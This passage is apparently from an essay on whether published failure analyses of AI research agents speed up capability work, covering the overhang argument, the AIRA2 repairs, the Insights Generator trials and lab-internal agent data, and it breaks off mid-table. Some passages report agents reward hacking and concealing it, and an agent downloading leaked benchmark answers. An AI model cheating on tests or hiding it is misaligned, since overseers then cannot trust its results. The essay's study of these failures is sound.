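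**Low investment.** It is harder to judge whether an overhang remains. Anthropic and OpenAI now offer their own agents, Claude Code and Codex, each optimised for its maker's models. If nobody had worked on scaffolds before, these specialised agents should do much better than simple scaffolds. METR's February comparison found no clear difference. METR resampled its results many times to test for chance. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's simple scaffold in 50.7% of the resamples, about the same as a coin toss. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5%.

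The researcher who ran this comparison thought that minor changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early, might make them moderately better. So some easy improvements probably remained, but there was no sign of many on these tasks.

By contrast, Synopticon Research's *Harness Effect* (2026) reports that three generations of Claude scored 18 to 36 percentage points higher on CORE-Bench Hard in Claude Code than in a scaffold from outside Anthropic. The benchmark tests whether agents can reproduce published scientific results from the papers' code. The gap shows that the choice of scaffold can matter a great deal for work that resembles research. It is weaker evidence of an overhang, meaning improvements that nobody has made yet, because anyone who uses Claude Code already has the gain. Weco AI's automated rewrite, which overtook the company's hand-built agent, is better evidence that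 some such improvements remain, though its gains were smaller in machine learning.

Christiano's rule implies that r should fall as investment rises, so it is probably below 0.5 for agents today. With r at 0.2 and v at 2, each day of acceleration causes a net loss of 0.6 days. v may also have fallen. Christiano valued later days more because AI would be powerful and people would be paying attention, and that period has partly arrived. If days now are already worth as much as later ones, v is 1, and the trade breaks even only if society gets back the entire day. Christiano expected the value of time to double several more times after 2023, so v may not have fallen that far. Still, anyone who repeats his break-even result today needs new reasons for the values of both r and v.

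Some people doubt that better scaffolds are waiting to be found but think there may be an overhang in post-training, because reasoning models improved so quickly once developers worked on it. If so, a failure analysis that helped with post-training could use up some of that overhang early. The analysis could also speed up development of the kind of system Christiano considered less safe.

### What remains of the argument

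Christiano's case for publishing does not depend on agents being safe or neglected. A commenter pointed this out in 2023, and Christiano agreed that the value of understanding was enough by itself to justify publishing. Even a critic who rejected his account of agents thought sharing information about capabilities was probably good overall.

Without the overhang, though, publishing does more harm. Suppose, for illustration, that Christiano's ratio of 5 to 10 assumed that later slowdowns would cancel half of the harm from acceleration. Without that assumption, the harm doubles and the ratio of benefit to harm falls to between 2.5 and 5. The benefit is still larger, but the original ratio was a guess, and if the benefit were only a few times smaller than he thought, publishing would do more harm than good.

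The ratio now depends mostly on his claim that outsiders learn more from these reports than developers do. It also requires that progress depend on so many other things, such as money, chips and trained people, that one kind of paper can't matter much. His view that recent progress owed little to detailed knowledge of models' limitations looks weaker now that developers use failure records to train models and rewrite scaffolds. But this does little to weaken his case for publishing as long as developers can use their own records instead.

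Publishing failure analyses has become more beneficial as reward hacking has spread. In 2023 readers mainly learned that agents got stuck, but now they may learn that an agent cheated and concealed it, which affects whether anyone should trust it with research. METR was reassured that people could detect such behaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse.

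Christiano's point that silence also carries risks still holds. He thought an attempt to limit public understanding could end in catastrophe, so he saw no option that was safe by default. This answers people who would withhold a report simply because they are uncertain. Its only reply to Conjecture's demand for strong evidence before anyone speeds up AI is that limiting public understanding should require equally strong evidence.

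### Lessons from safety reporting

People who study AI regulation reach a similar conclusion without relying on any view about agents or overhangs. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) draws on industries such as aviation, healthcare and finance, where organisations have long had to report failures. It argues that reports of AI failures would help other developers improve their precautions and would let officials write rules that fit the technology. Reports also let outsiders check a company's safety claims, which puts pressure on less careful companies.

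Kolt and colleagues point out that the AI Incident Database, which contains more than 2,000 reports, covers only tangible harm from AI systems in use. It leaves out near misses, which are failures that could have caused harm but didn't. A research agent that makes up a result during a test harms nobody, so such a database would not record it, but a failure analysis would.

Developers who report their own failures may give away trade secrets, damage their reputations, invite lawsuits or fall behind competitors who report nothing. Outside researchers who test a public model avoid most of these problems, which is a reason to value their reports. METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol fell between these two cases, because OpenAI gave METR confidential information and had to approve the published text. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation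 as formal oversight.

Kolt and colleagues propose that developers tell only governments how they build their systems, but share information about risks and safeguards with independent experts and other participating developers as well. They acknowledge that the two kinds of information overlap, and in a failure analysis of a research agent they overlap considerably. Kolt and colleagues count signs of long-term planning among the dangerous capabilities that developers should report to each other. But an explanation of why an agent cannot yet plan for five days, and what would fix it, is also information about how to build a better agent.

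The comparison with aviation fails because repairing a research agent may be what critics of publication fear. When a manufacturer reads an accident report and repairs the fault, passengers are safer and nobody wishes the repair had come later. The effect of repairing an agent depends largely on the fault. Stopping an agent from inventing results makes it more useful but also easier to trust, while stopping it from giving up after 26 hours mainly makes it more capable.

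## Whether a written diagnosis leads to a repair

Meta built AIRA₂ to remove three bottlenecks in AIRA-dojo, an earlier research agent that enters machine-learning competitions. Edan Toledo and colleagues published the diagnosis in 2025, and *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes the repairs.

### Three bottlenecks and three changes

Both agents improve programs by trial and error. They pick one of the programs written so far, change it, run it to train a model, and use the score to decide what to try next.

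AIRA-dojo ran its experiments on a single GPU and waited for each one to finish before planning the next. In competitions that need a lot of computing, this limits an agent to about 1 to 20 programs a day. AIRA₂ has eight GPUs with a worker on each. Whenever a worker finishes, a central program gives it another candidate program to improve, so no worker has to wait for the others.

Long runs also seemed to make the agent worse. AIRA-dojo chose between programs by scoring them on validation data held out from the training data, but the competition judged the final choice on hidden test data. When Toledo and colleagues picked the final program by its test score, the agent's medal rate rose by 9 to 13 percentage points, because the agent had often found a better program than the one it submitted. They blamed overfitting. An agent that tries enough programs will eventually find one that scores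 well on the validation data by chance and is no better on new data.

AIRA₂'s workers no longer score their own programs. The central program divides the data once, hides the answers to two of the parts, and evaluates every candidate the same way. Scores on one hidden part guide the search, and scores on the other are used only to choose the final program.

The remaining bottleneck was the fixed prompts that AIRA-dojo used to change a program, such as one for debugging. Each prompt got a single reply, so the model could not test its changes. Toledo and colleagues found that advanced search methods did no better than simple ones when they used these prompts. In AIRA₂, a small agent makes each change and can run code, read the error message and try again before returning the program.

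Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested AIRA₂ on MLE-bench-30, a set of 30 past competitions from the data science site Kaggle. They measured its percentile rank, which shows where the agent would have finished on the human leaderboard:

P = (N − R) / (N − 1) × 100

N is the number of entries and R is the agent's place, so first place scores 100 and last place scores 0. After 24 hours, AIRA₂ averaged 81.5, compared with 72.7 for CobraAgent, the best competing agent, and 39.5 for AIRA-dojo.

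### How much of the gain came from the diagnosis

AIRA₂ scored 81.5 with Gemini 3.1, while AIRA-dojo used the older Gemini 3.0. AIRA₂ also had eight GPUs, compared with one for AIRA-dojo. With Gemini 3.0, AIRA₂ scored 71.8, slightly less than CobraAgent, which ran on Gemini 3.1 models.

A fairer comparison holds the model and GPU time fixed. AIRA₂ uses 24 GPU-hours in three hours on eight GPUs, the same as AIRA-dojo uses in a day on one. At that point, with both systems using Gemini 3.0, AIRA₂ scores 59.9 and AIRA-dojo scores 39.5. So neither a newer model nor more GPU time can explain about 20 points of the 42-point improvement.

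To find out which changes mattered, Hambardzumyan and colleagues removed them one at a time. All of these versions used Gemini 3.0:

| Version of AIRA₂ | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, with eight GPUs | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| One GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Workers score their own programs | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Workers never build on earlier programs | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
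| Fixed prompts | 54.4 | 68.6 | 73.7 |

The extra GPUs and the new evaluation each added 15 points after a day. But the GPUs raised the final score only because workers could build on one another's programs. When every attempt started from scratch, eight GPUs reached about the same final score as one. A developer who read the diagnosis "too few experiments" and only bought more GPUs would mostly have reached the old score sooner.

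The experiments also showed that Toledo and colleagues had been partly wrong about what caused the decline over long runs. The decline returned when the workers went back to scoring themselves and disappeared under the fixed evaluation. The agent also did almost equally well whether it chose its final program with the data that had guided the search or with untouched data. If overfitting had caused the decline, the agent should have done clearly worse with the data that had guided the search.

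Hambardzumyan and colleagues concluded that most of what had looked like overfitting was noise. Workers had scored their programs on changing splits of the data, so some weak programs won by luck, and bugs gave others perfect scores. They added that real overfitting may still become a problem as agents get more compute.

Fixed prompts also limit an agent less than they had seemed to, since it reaches nearly the same score with them, only more slowly. They lowered the score by 5.5 points after three hours but by only 2.3 after 72, and from 24 hours onwards the gap is smaller than the standard error of either score.

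The repair worked despite these mistakes because a fixed, external evaluation removes noise as well as reducing overfitting. A developer who acted only on the word "overfitting" would probably have held back some data for the final choice, which turned out to be the least important part of the repair, and left the rest of the evaluation unchanged.

AIRA₂ is weak evidence for the roadmap effect. Toledo is one of its lead authors, so the team already had the diagnosis and could have acted on it without publishing it. The other eight agents in the comparison also beat AIRA-dojo, but there is no evidence that their developers used AIRA-dojo's analysis.

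The score of one of those agents, FM-Agent 2.0, suggests that a developer could ignore a large part of the analysis. With Gemini 3.0 on a single GPU, FM-Agent 2.0 scored 69.6 and AIRA₂ scored 56.8. The comparison is a little unfair to AIRA₂, which is designed for many GPUs and sets aside a fifth of its training data for evaluation. Still, FM-Agent's developers got most of the way to AIRA₂'s eight-GPU score without removing the bottleneck that AIRA₂ uses the most hardware to address.

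The new evaluation also stopped only one way of cheating. It hid the answers inside the system, but the agent could still find copies on the internet. On AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 tasks from recent research, AIRA₂ beat the best published result on 11. Hambardzumyan and colleagues checked the code and found leaked data or another unfair advantage in five of the 11. In a task about financial questions, the agent had downloaded the original dataset from a public repository and looked up the answers.

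### Trials with outside engineers

Meta's developers were repairing an agent they knew well, whereas readers of a published analysis usually know less about the agent. The closest test of that situation comes from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that writes failure analyses. The tool reads a sample of runs, proposes explanations, and tests each one against all the runs. It reports the explanations that hold up, with a count, examples and a suggested fix.

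In the main trial of Insights Generator, 12 professional software engineers each had 90 minutes to improve the scaffold of an agent that edits spreadsheets. Six received a report from Insights Generator, and the other six received one from the strongest rival, Claude Code working with helper agents. The engineers didn't know which tool had written their report. The unmodified agent solved 27.0% of a separate set of test tasks. The engineers raised this to an average of 43.2% with the rival's report and 57.4% with the Insights Generator report.

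The 14.2-point difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.016), but its size is very uncertain because there were so few people (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 24.8 points).

The gains over the unmodified agent are even less certain, because the paper gives different starting scores for it. The engineers' instructions listed 44% on a smaller set of tasks, and an automated experiment on the same benchmark started from 41 to 44%. If the agent started near 44%, the rival's report brought no improvement. The difference between the groups is a safer figure because it doesn't depend on the starting score.

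Manglik and colleagues repeated the trial on APEX-Agents, a benchmark of long professional tasks that require reading documents, this time with eight engineers in each group and two hours for each engineer. The agent's score rose from 19.4% to 20.5% with the Insights Generator report and fell to 18.4% with the rival's. The gain was about one and a half tasks out of 144, and the difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053).

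Every engineer in both trials had a report. The trials therefore show that one report can be more useful than another, but not how much a competent engineer gains from having a report at all. None of the tasks was machine-learning research, and Scale AI's researchers were testing their own tool.

### Repairs without a report

The automated experiment does include the missing comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 took the engineers' place and revised the scaffold over several rounds. It received a new report every round in one arm, the raw runs in another, and only the scaffold's code in a third. The table gives the score of the version that did best on a separate validation set, because a developer would normally keep that version. The last column shows the best score of any version, though nobody could have known in advance which version that would be.

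| What the model received | Spreadsheet tasks, second trial | APEX-Agents, of 144 | APEX-Agents, best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insights Generator reports | 87.9% | 28 | 42 |
| Reports from Claude Code with helpers | 81.8% | 23 | 32 |
| Raw runs, no report | 82.8% | 39 | 39 |
| Scaffold code only | 75.8% | 35 | 35 |
| Nothing (unmodified agent) | 41–44% | 30.8 | 30.8 |

On the spreadsheet tasks, the model achieved roughly three-quarters of the gain without seeing any failures. In the other spreadsheet trial, it scored 80% both with the code alone and with Insights Generator reports. Anyone who read the code carefully could apparently have seen many of the faults.

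On spreadsheets, the raw runs were about as useful as the rival's reports, and on APEX-Agents they were more useful. This fits the earlier result from Lee and colleagues, whose automated improver gained a lot from full logs and almost nothing from summaries. The best Insights Generator version solved the most APEX-Agents tasks, but it was the best of seven rounds, while the arm with raw runs had only two. Each APEX-Agents figure also comes from a single trial, so differences of a few tasks mean little.

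New reports were more clearly useful for catching bad repairs. In the first spreadsheet trial, the model that saw only the code told the agent to write its best estimate whenever it was unsure of a value. But some cells were supposed to stay blank, and the score dropped from 80% to 58%. The model had no record of the new failures and did not recover in the next round. In the APEX-Agents trial, the model with Insights Generator reports also made a harmful change. It added a planning step, after which the agent sometimes submitted plans instead of answers. The next report identified the problem, and the model undid the change.

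A published analysis describes the agent as it was before the repair, so a developer who acts on it has to run the modified agent and read new logs. The analysis might save the developer the first round of diagnosis but not the later ones.

### Repairs that failed

Kirgis and colleagues had more experience with their agents than any outside reader would have, but they still could not repair them. They gave each agent six days and $3,000 in model credits to answer the central question of an unpublished paper. One question was about controlling a language model's personality, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data has become unreliable. In pilot runs the agents had settled on an approach too quickly, so the researchers barred each agent from writing its paper for the first 48 hours unless a helper agent judged that it had explored enough.

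The agent working on personality planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then never changed direction again, although it had 110 hours left. Both agents had dropped promising ideas after testing them on small datasets. The rule controlled when an agent could start writing, so it didn't address the fault, which was that the agents gave up on ideas with too little evidence.

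The researchers also tried an automated repair. They read the pilot logs themselves, then gave Claude Fable 5 the results, the full log and the scaffold's documentation, and asked it to prevent the same failures. It made sweeping changes based on a single example and swapped rules in and out, but none of this seemed to address the main problems. Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which may have contributed to the failure. The attempt therefore doesn't show that a model could never make such repairs, especially since Weco AI's system improved a research agent by rewriting it.

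Giving the agents another 24 hours did not help either. Both had stopped before the original deadline with papers that their own reviewer still rejected and a list of what they would do with more time. One agent spent nine of the extra hours testing a new method, which failed. The other submitted its final draft with two hours left, 59% of its model credits unspent, and another "Weak Reject" from its reviewer.

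*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) reports the same result with a different model. The researchers took five recent papers, removed each paper's new method from its code, and asked an agent running GPT-5 to invent a method that would beat the older ones. The agent succeeded in 1 of 15 runs. It normally had 12 hours and $10 for calls to the model. The researchers also resumed the best run on each task with another 12 hours and $10, but most of these runs spent the extra time on retries and made no further progress.

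The researchers had noticed that the agent was particularly bad at running several experiments at once, so they gave it a tool for starting jobs in the background, checking on them and setting time limits. The agent's average score, measured as a fraction of the score of the method removed from each paper, was 0.39 without the tool and 0.13 with it. The first figure is averaged over three runs per task, and the second comes from one run per task. In one task, where it scored zero with the tool, the agent started three jobs, saw that their logs were empty, assumed they had failed and cancelled all of them after 52 minutes.

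Parallel experiments were also one of the main repairs in AIRA₂, where they worked, probably because ordinary software managed them. The software assigns the jobs, waits for the results and records the scores, and each worker only has to improve one program. In ResearchGym the model had to do this managing itself, which it was bad at. A developer who reads only "run more experiments in parallel" in a report could easily build the wrong repair, because the phrase describes both.

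A repair can also remove a symptom without improving the project. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, they put the agent in a loop that restarted it whenever it stopped early and showed it a fresh review of its paper. The agent no longer left money unspent, but it used up the $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money moving between hypotheses, began to test one at a larger scale only when its funds were running out, and had a few hundred dollars left for writing. The paper had many of the same weaknesses as before, although the agent found a dataset with real changes over time or place, a kind that earlier agents had mostly avoided.

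### Why a label is not a cause

A label such as "stops early" can cover several causes, as the invented example of the agent with $720 left showed, and reading the logs does not always reveal the right one. Kirgis and colleagues still disagree about why their agents responded so poorly to criticism. Reports from automated tools have a similar weakness. Manglik and colleagues had a language model check findings from all the tools against the runs they cited, and it judged about 82% fully supported. The other 18% could lead a developer to look for a fault that doesn't exist or is less common than the report claims.

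A reader also can't easily tell which report will be useful. Twelve experts rated the individual findings in one Insights Generator report and one from the rival, without knowing which was which. The average ratings were 4.25 and 4.22 out of 5, and the two reports scored almost the same on how practical their suggestions were. Yet in the trial with engineers, the group with the Insights Generator report finished 14 points ahead.

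An experiment can test a proposed cause by changing one thing at a time. AIRA₂ tested overfitting as a cause by varying only the data used to choose the final program.

Garikaparthi and colleagues used the same approach to test whether their agent lacked ideas or could not carry them out. They gave it the main idea behind each paper's missing method, but no code or settings. The agent still did not beat the older methods on the main measure of any task, which suggests that a lack of ideas was not its main problem.

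One task was to train a system to generate extra practice data for another model. The agent's plan showed that it had understood the hint, but the generator never produced any data, and the final score was about 2% of the published one. The hint seems to have helped on a task about processing materials-science text, where the agent reached 83% of the published score, compared with 49% in its best run without a hint. Each task had only one run with hints, so these differences could be luck. Garikaparthi and colleagues concluded that carrying out ideas was a bigger obstacle for the agents than coming up with them.

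Kirgis and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion from ResearchGym. Their agents ran hundreds of experiments, fixed broken GPU environments and overcame all but one technical obstacle without help, but failed at judging and revising ideas. A developer who read only their paper would try to improve the agents' judgment, whereas ResearchGym alone would lead them to work on debugging and job control.

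Both may be right about the agents they studied. The ResearchGym agent ran on GPT-5 with a budget of $10, while Kirgis and colleagues gave $3,000 to agents running Opus 4.8, a newer model. The results also suggest that a diagnosis can go out of date quickly. The agents did not get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve, although nearly all the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues asked before the experiments had expected this. A developer who planned repairs for these agents from an older failure analysis might have spent months on a fault that the newer model no longer had.

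### When a correct repair seems to fail

A failed repair doesn't prove the diagnosis was wrong, because an agent can have several faults and any one of them may ruin a project. Suppose an agent succeeds only if it avoids five faults, and each fault occurs in 60% of runs, independently of the others. The agent succeeds in 0.4⁵ of its runs, or about 1%. A perfect repair of one fault raises this to 0.4⁴, or 2.6%. A developer who tests the repaired agent 20 times will probably see no successes, and may conclude that the repair was useless. If the developer has already removed the other four faults, the same repair raises the success rate from 40% to 100%.

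Research agents have many faults, although these are not independent. Fei and colleagues attached about 16 labels to each of their runs. The minimum time for exploration may have been a small improvement that could not make up for a paper's many other problems.

The same arithmetic applies to the results for AIRA₂. Hambardzumyan and colleagues removed changes from a complete agent, so the 15 points for the new evaluation are its contribution when the other changes are already in place. Making that change alone to AIRA-dojo might have improved its score much less.

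Published diagnoses are harder to use than they look, because a developer with a correct list of five faults may see no benefit until most of them are repaired. A finer measure of success makes progress easier to see. AIRA₂'s developers could watch a percentile rank rise by a few points, while Kirgis and colleagues had only two papers to judge by, and human experts rejected both.

### Which faults a report helps to repair

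Most of the repairs that worked in these studies fixed faults that ordinary software could prevent. In the first spreadsheet trial, the first Insights Generator report traced 84% of failures to the agent writing formulas into cells with a library that stores them as text and never calculates the result. A later report found that when the model replied in plain English, the scaffold sometimes tried to run the reply as code. An engineer who reads either finding knows which part of the program to change and can check the repair within minutes.

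Reports are less useful when the repair is to tell the model to behave differently. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents explicit length limits, rules about exploration and instructions to use certain reviewing tools. The agents acknowledged the exploration rules early on and later ignored them. Both final papers ran to a tenth page, over the nine-page limit. That fault is easy to repair, because a program can count pages and reject a paper that is too long. No similar check exists for whether an agent gave up on a good idea too soon, because making that check would require the judgment the agent lacks.

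Kirgis and colleagues asked 12 collaborators in advance whether a stronger scaffold could fix the problem if the agents failed to make even moderate progress. Three said yes, one said no and eight said maybe. When the model was allowed to reason for longer, it produced better literature reviews and clearer writing than in the pilots, but the same failure modes remained.

Training may correct faults of judgment better than scaffolding does. The AI reviewers in these experiments raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and their scores could in principle serve as a reward in training. But both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the reviewers recognise good research or reject most papers. A developer would need to know this before training on the reviewers' scores, and can't learn it from a failure analysis that contains only failures.

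## Whether developers would find the same faults unaided

Publishing these analyses may change very little, because a company that builds research agents has far more logs than any outsider, runs stronger models than it sells, and has a commercial reason to fix their faults. By the time a university group has described a fault, the company's engineers may have seen it hundreds of times. Christiano expressed a similar view when he argued that insiders learn the least from such reports, as did the METR employee who said that AI companies don't need persuading about self-improving AI.

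### What OpenAI and Anthropic can see

The best evidence for this view is what the leading laboratories say about their own agents. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks for a human supervisor, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of agent time a day, at the prices it charges customers. At that rate, the researcher would use up the model budget of one of Kirgis and colleagues' agents in five days. The heaviest tenth of users exceeded $7,000 a day.

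OpenAI also uses a classifier, itself an AI agent, to study these sessions. It estimates how long each task would take a person and whether the agent succeeded. From January to July, success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

An intervention can serve as a small failure analysis. A researcher notices that the agent is going wrong and tells it what to do instead, and the log records whether that worked. Some interventions, though, are probably just a researcher changing their mind. OpenAI doesn't say whether it uses these records to fix its agents, but no outside group has nearly as many.

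The figure also shows that noticing a fault is often not enough to fix it. OpenAI's researchers correct their agents every day, and the agents still need correcting. If the hard part is fixing the fault, an outside report that only describes the symptom again won't help much, because it would have to explain the cause better than OpenAI's own staff can.

Anthropic has a similar advantage. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises.

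To produce this estimate, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Claude models then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and rated how much of the work was automated. Anthropic acknowledges that this has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

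The 26% is a share of work and doesn't show where Claude fails, but it is relevant here because only Anthropic could have searched those records. According to Raj in *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic says it will keep publishing such figures to narrow the gap between what laboratories and the public know.

### Older and restricted models

Outside evaluators often cannot test the model that matters most. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5 at full strength on AI research, and they are still trying to get full access. Some models are not available to outsiders at all. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes the analyst Peter Wildeford's point that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than the public ones. Outsiders who publish a fault in August therefore cannot check whether it had already disappeared from the internal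 model in May.

They also have to work from very little data. In July, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much coding agents had increased the output of Anthropic's researchers. He began with one published figure, that Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. He had to assume the new code was as good and as concise as the old. He concluded that output per researcher had more than doubled, but some of his colleagues disagreed.

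METR later got inside access, including staff interviews and test scores for unreleased models. In November it concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR could not have reached that conclusion from public data, though it doesn't confirm Kwa's estimate, which was about the output of individual researchers.

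Some evidence also suggests that Anthropic already knew about one of the faults that Kirgis and colleagues reported in August, the failure to abandon a bad approach. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and presented internal evidence. According to a summary by gentic.news, Anthropic wrote that people still had better research judgment, including about when an approach is a dead end. Anthropic also compared the next steps that its models and its researchers chose during research sessions. The best model made the better choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

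So Anthropic knew the symptom in general terms and was measuring something close to it, but may not have known details such as how early the agents stopped exploring.

### Faults that insiders may miss

Developers who have the logs may not read them. Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of these. Business Today reports that one or two in every 1,000 transcripts are flagged. If both figures describe the same system, it processes 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and people see about one in every one to two million.

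This system screens for dangerous behaviour, and other Anthropic staff may well read logs for signs of poor research. But a company with 50 million transcripts can overlook a pattern that three experts would find by reading 50 runs closely.

Everyday logs also contain few examples of the faults that are hardest to diagnose. OpenAI's success rates cover only tasks whose outcome the classifier could determine. A crashed program leaves clear evidence of failure, but an agent that drops a good idea too early usually doesn't. OpenAI's researchers also seldom leave such decisions to agents. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what their agents wrote, and people still decide which ideas and results to pursue. At Anthropic, Claude does not work fully autonomously in any area the company has measured.

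Kirgis and colleagues found their faults by giving agents whole projects, so a developer that only read its everyday logs could easily have missed them. But a developer could run the same test. It has unpublished research to use, the researchers who wrote it work in the same building, and the $3,000 cost is trivial. Its advantage on these faults depends on whether it has thought to look for them, and outsiders don't know if it has.

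Internal measurements can also be too generous. The gentic.news summary gives Claude a 76% success rate on the hardest open-ended tasks in May. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a language model judged the open-ended sessions in Anthropic's post. In their own experiments, the agents' built-in reviewer mostly gave a "Weak Reject" to papers that the human experts rejected outright. This suggests that human experts can find weaknesses that an automated judge treats as minor. It doesn't show that Anthropic's figure is wrong, because the tasks and models were different.

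Staff opinion isn't always a good substitute. Anthropic argued that the risks from automated research were low, partly on the basis of a survey of how its staff used a model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

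### Independent rediscovery

If separate groups keep finding the same fault, a developer would probably have found it too. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 projects that had each extended the same benchmark for industrial-maintenance agents. Three of them identified the same bottleneck, a slow channel for messages between the agents and their tools.

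This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Patel and colleagues describe the 14 studies as unpublished reports, and they decline to call the results independent replication because the groups had institutional ties. Several of the projects were final assignments for the same course at Columbia University. Each group also changed a different part of the system, so the other 11 may never have looked for delays. Delays are also unusually easy to find, because standard software can time each step of a program.

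One of the groups found a fault that needed more interpretation. In 35.5% of runs, the original agent made unnecessary calls to an expensive tool, nearly all on problems the tool wasn't meant for. When the group made the agent use the tool only when needed, the share of fully correct runs rose from 13.0% to 30.4%. Patel and colleagues attribute this finding to only one group, so even a fault that affects a third of runs may go unreported until somebody checks for it.

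Some examples are closer to AI research. Kirgis and colleagues mention PostTrainBench, a test in which agents train small language models. According to a note on its leaderboard, someone had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue whenever it stopped before its time ran out. Kirgis and colleagues saw the same early stopping, and the people running PostTrainBench had evidently noticed it and worked around it. Kirgis and colleagues also cite an experiment by the AI Village project in which agents chose their data badly, as the agents in their own work had. This example is less independent because the researcher who reported it is one of their co-authors.

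Many of the faults were also predictable. Before seeing any results, 10 of 12 collaborators told Kirgis and colleagues that the agents would take shortcuts a skilled researcher would avoid, and 7 of 11 expected obvious formatting errors. Both predictions were correct. Engineers who work with agents all day could presumably have made the same predictions.

But seven of the 11 also expected the agents to cherry-pick results or to keep trying analyses until one looked significant. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant misrepresentation of results, and the agents had dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them. Experienced people can therefore list plausible faults without a report, but they need to read runs to find out which are real, and developers can read their own.

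### Outside work that laboratories have used

No leading laboratory seems to have publicly credited an outside failure analysis for a change to its research agent. Such a credit would be a clear counterexample to the claim that developers would find the same faults unaided. AIRA₂ fixed faults identified in published work, but one of its lead authors had also led the diagnosis.

The closest examples involve measurement. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, divides AI research and development into six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Soon after Epoch published this scheme, OpenAI adopted it to classify what its agents were doing. Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of the work uses Epoch's scale of automation. Staff at both companies therefore read outside work on automated research and use it when it's convenient. Both companies used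 Epoch's schemes to describe their agents, but there is no sign that either used them to repair one.

Anthropic may also have responded to METR's criticism of its risk report. METR wrote two versions of its review, one of which accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. But revising a report is much easier than repairing an agent.

The lack of public credit is only weak evidence that outside analyses have no effect. Companies have little reason to tell competitors which papers were useful, and an engineer who reads a diagnosis may later forget where the idea came from.

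### Leading and following developers

Anthropic believes that some information about research speed would help its competitors. According to thezvi, it redacted much of METR's November report before publication, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

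McCandlish was giving an insider's account of what makes Anthropic's research faster. A report on a public model's faults contains much less of this information. McCandlish also acknowledged that Anthropic had a commercial motive for the redactions. Still, his statement fits the idea that the leading developers have knowledge that others lack and could use.

Smaller companies and developers of open-weight models have fewer logs to learn from, and probably less experience giving agents projects that last several days. A published analysis could save them months, particularly if it includes the logs.

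It's hard to say how far behind these developers are. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the best closed model 3.3% ahead of the best open-weight model in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024. These figures come from a leaderboard where people choose between two models' answers. Anthropic scored 1,503 and DeepSeek 1,424, which means voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 61% of the time. The gap in research agents could be much larger, because a good chat answer requires none of the budgeting or backtracking that a week-long project does.

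Academic teams have the most to learn, since many could not pay for even one of Kirgis and colleagues' runs. Kirgis and colleagues released their agents' detailed logs for one of the two projects, and a student can now study them for free. Academic teams seldom train the most capable systems, so what they learn affects those systems only indirectly. A company might copy a scaffold that an academic team has published, but it would then benefit from the team's fix as well as the original diagnosis.

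### An estimate of the time saved

Suppose a developer would have repaired a fault without the help of a report, m months after the report appears. If the developer uses the report, the repair comes earlier by a fraction f of that time. The developer may already know about the fault, ignore the report or misunderstand it, so let p be the probability that the report speeds up the repair. On average, the report brings the repair forward by p × f × m months.

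The repair also has to speed up capability work. If it makes that work faster by a fraction g, the developer gains

E = g × p × f × m

months of progress. Say a leading laboratory would have repaired the fault in two months, the report could halve that time, and there is a 20% chance that the laboratory uses it. The repair comes forward by an average of 0.2 months, or six days. If the repair makes research 2% faster, six days of having it are worth 0.12 days, or about three hours.

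The table compares this with three other cases. All the inputs are invented, to show how the result depends on them:

| Developer | m (months) | f | p | g | Repair comes forward by | Progress gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory, ordinary fault | 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2% | 6 days | 3 hours |
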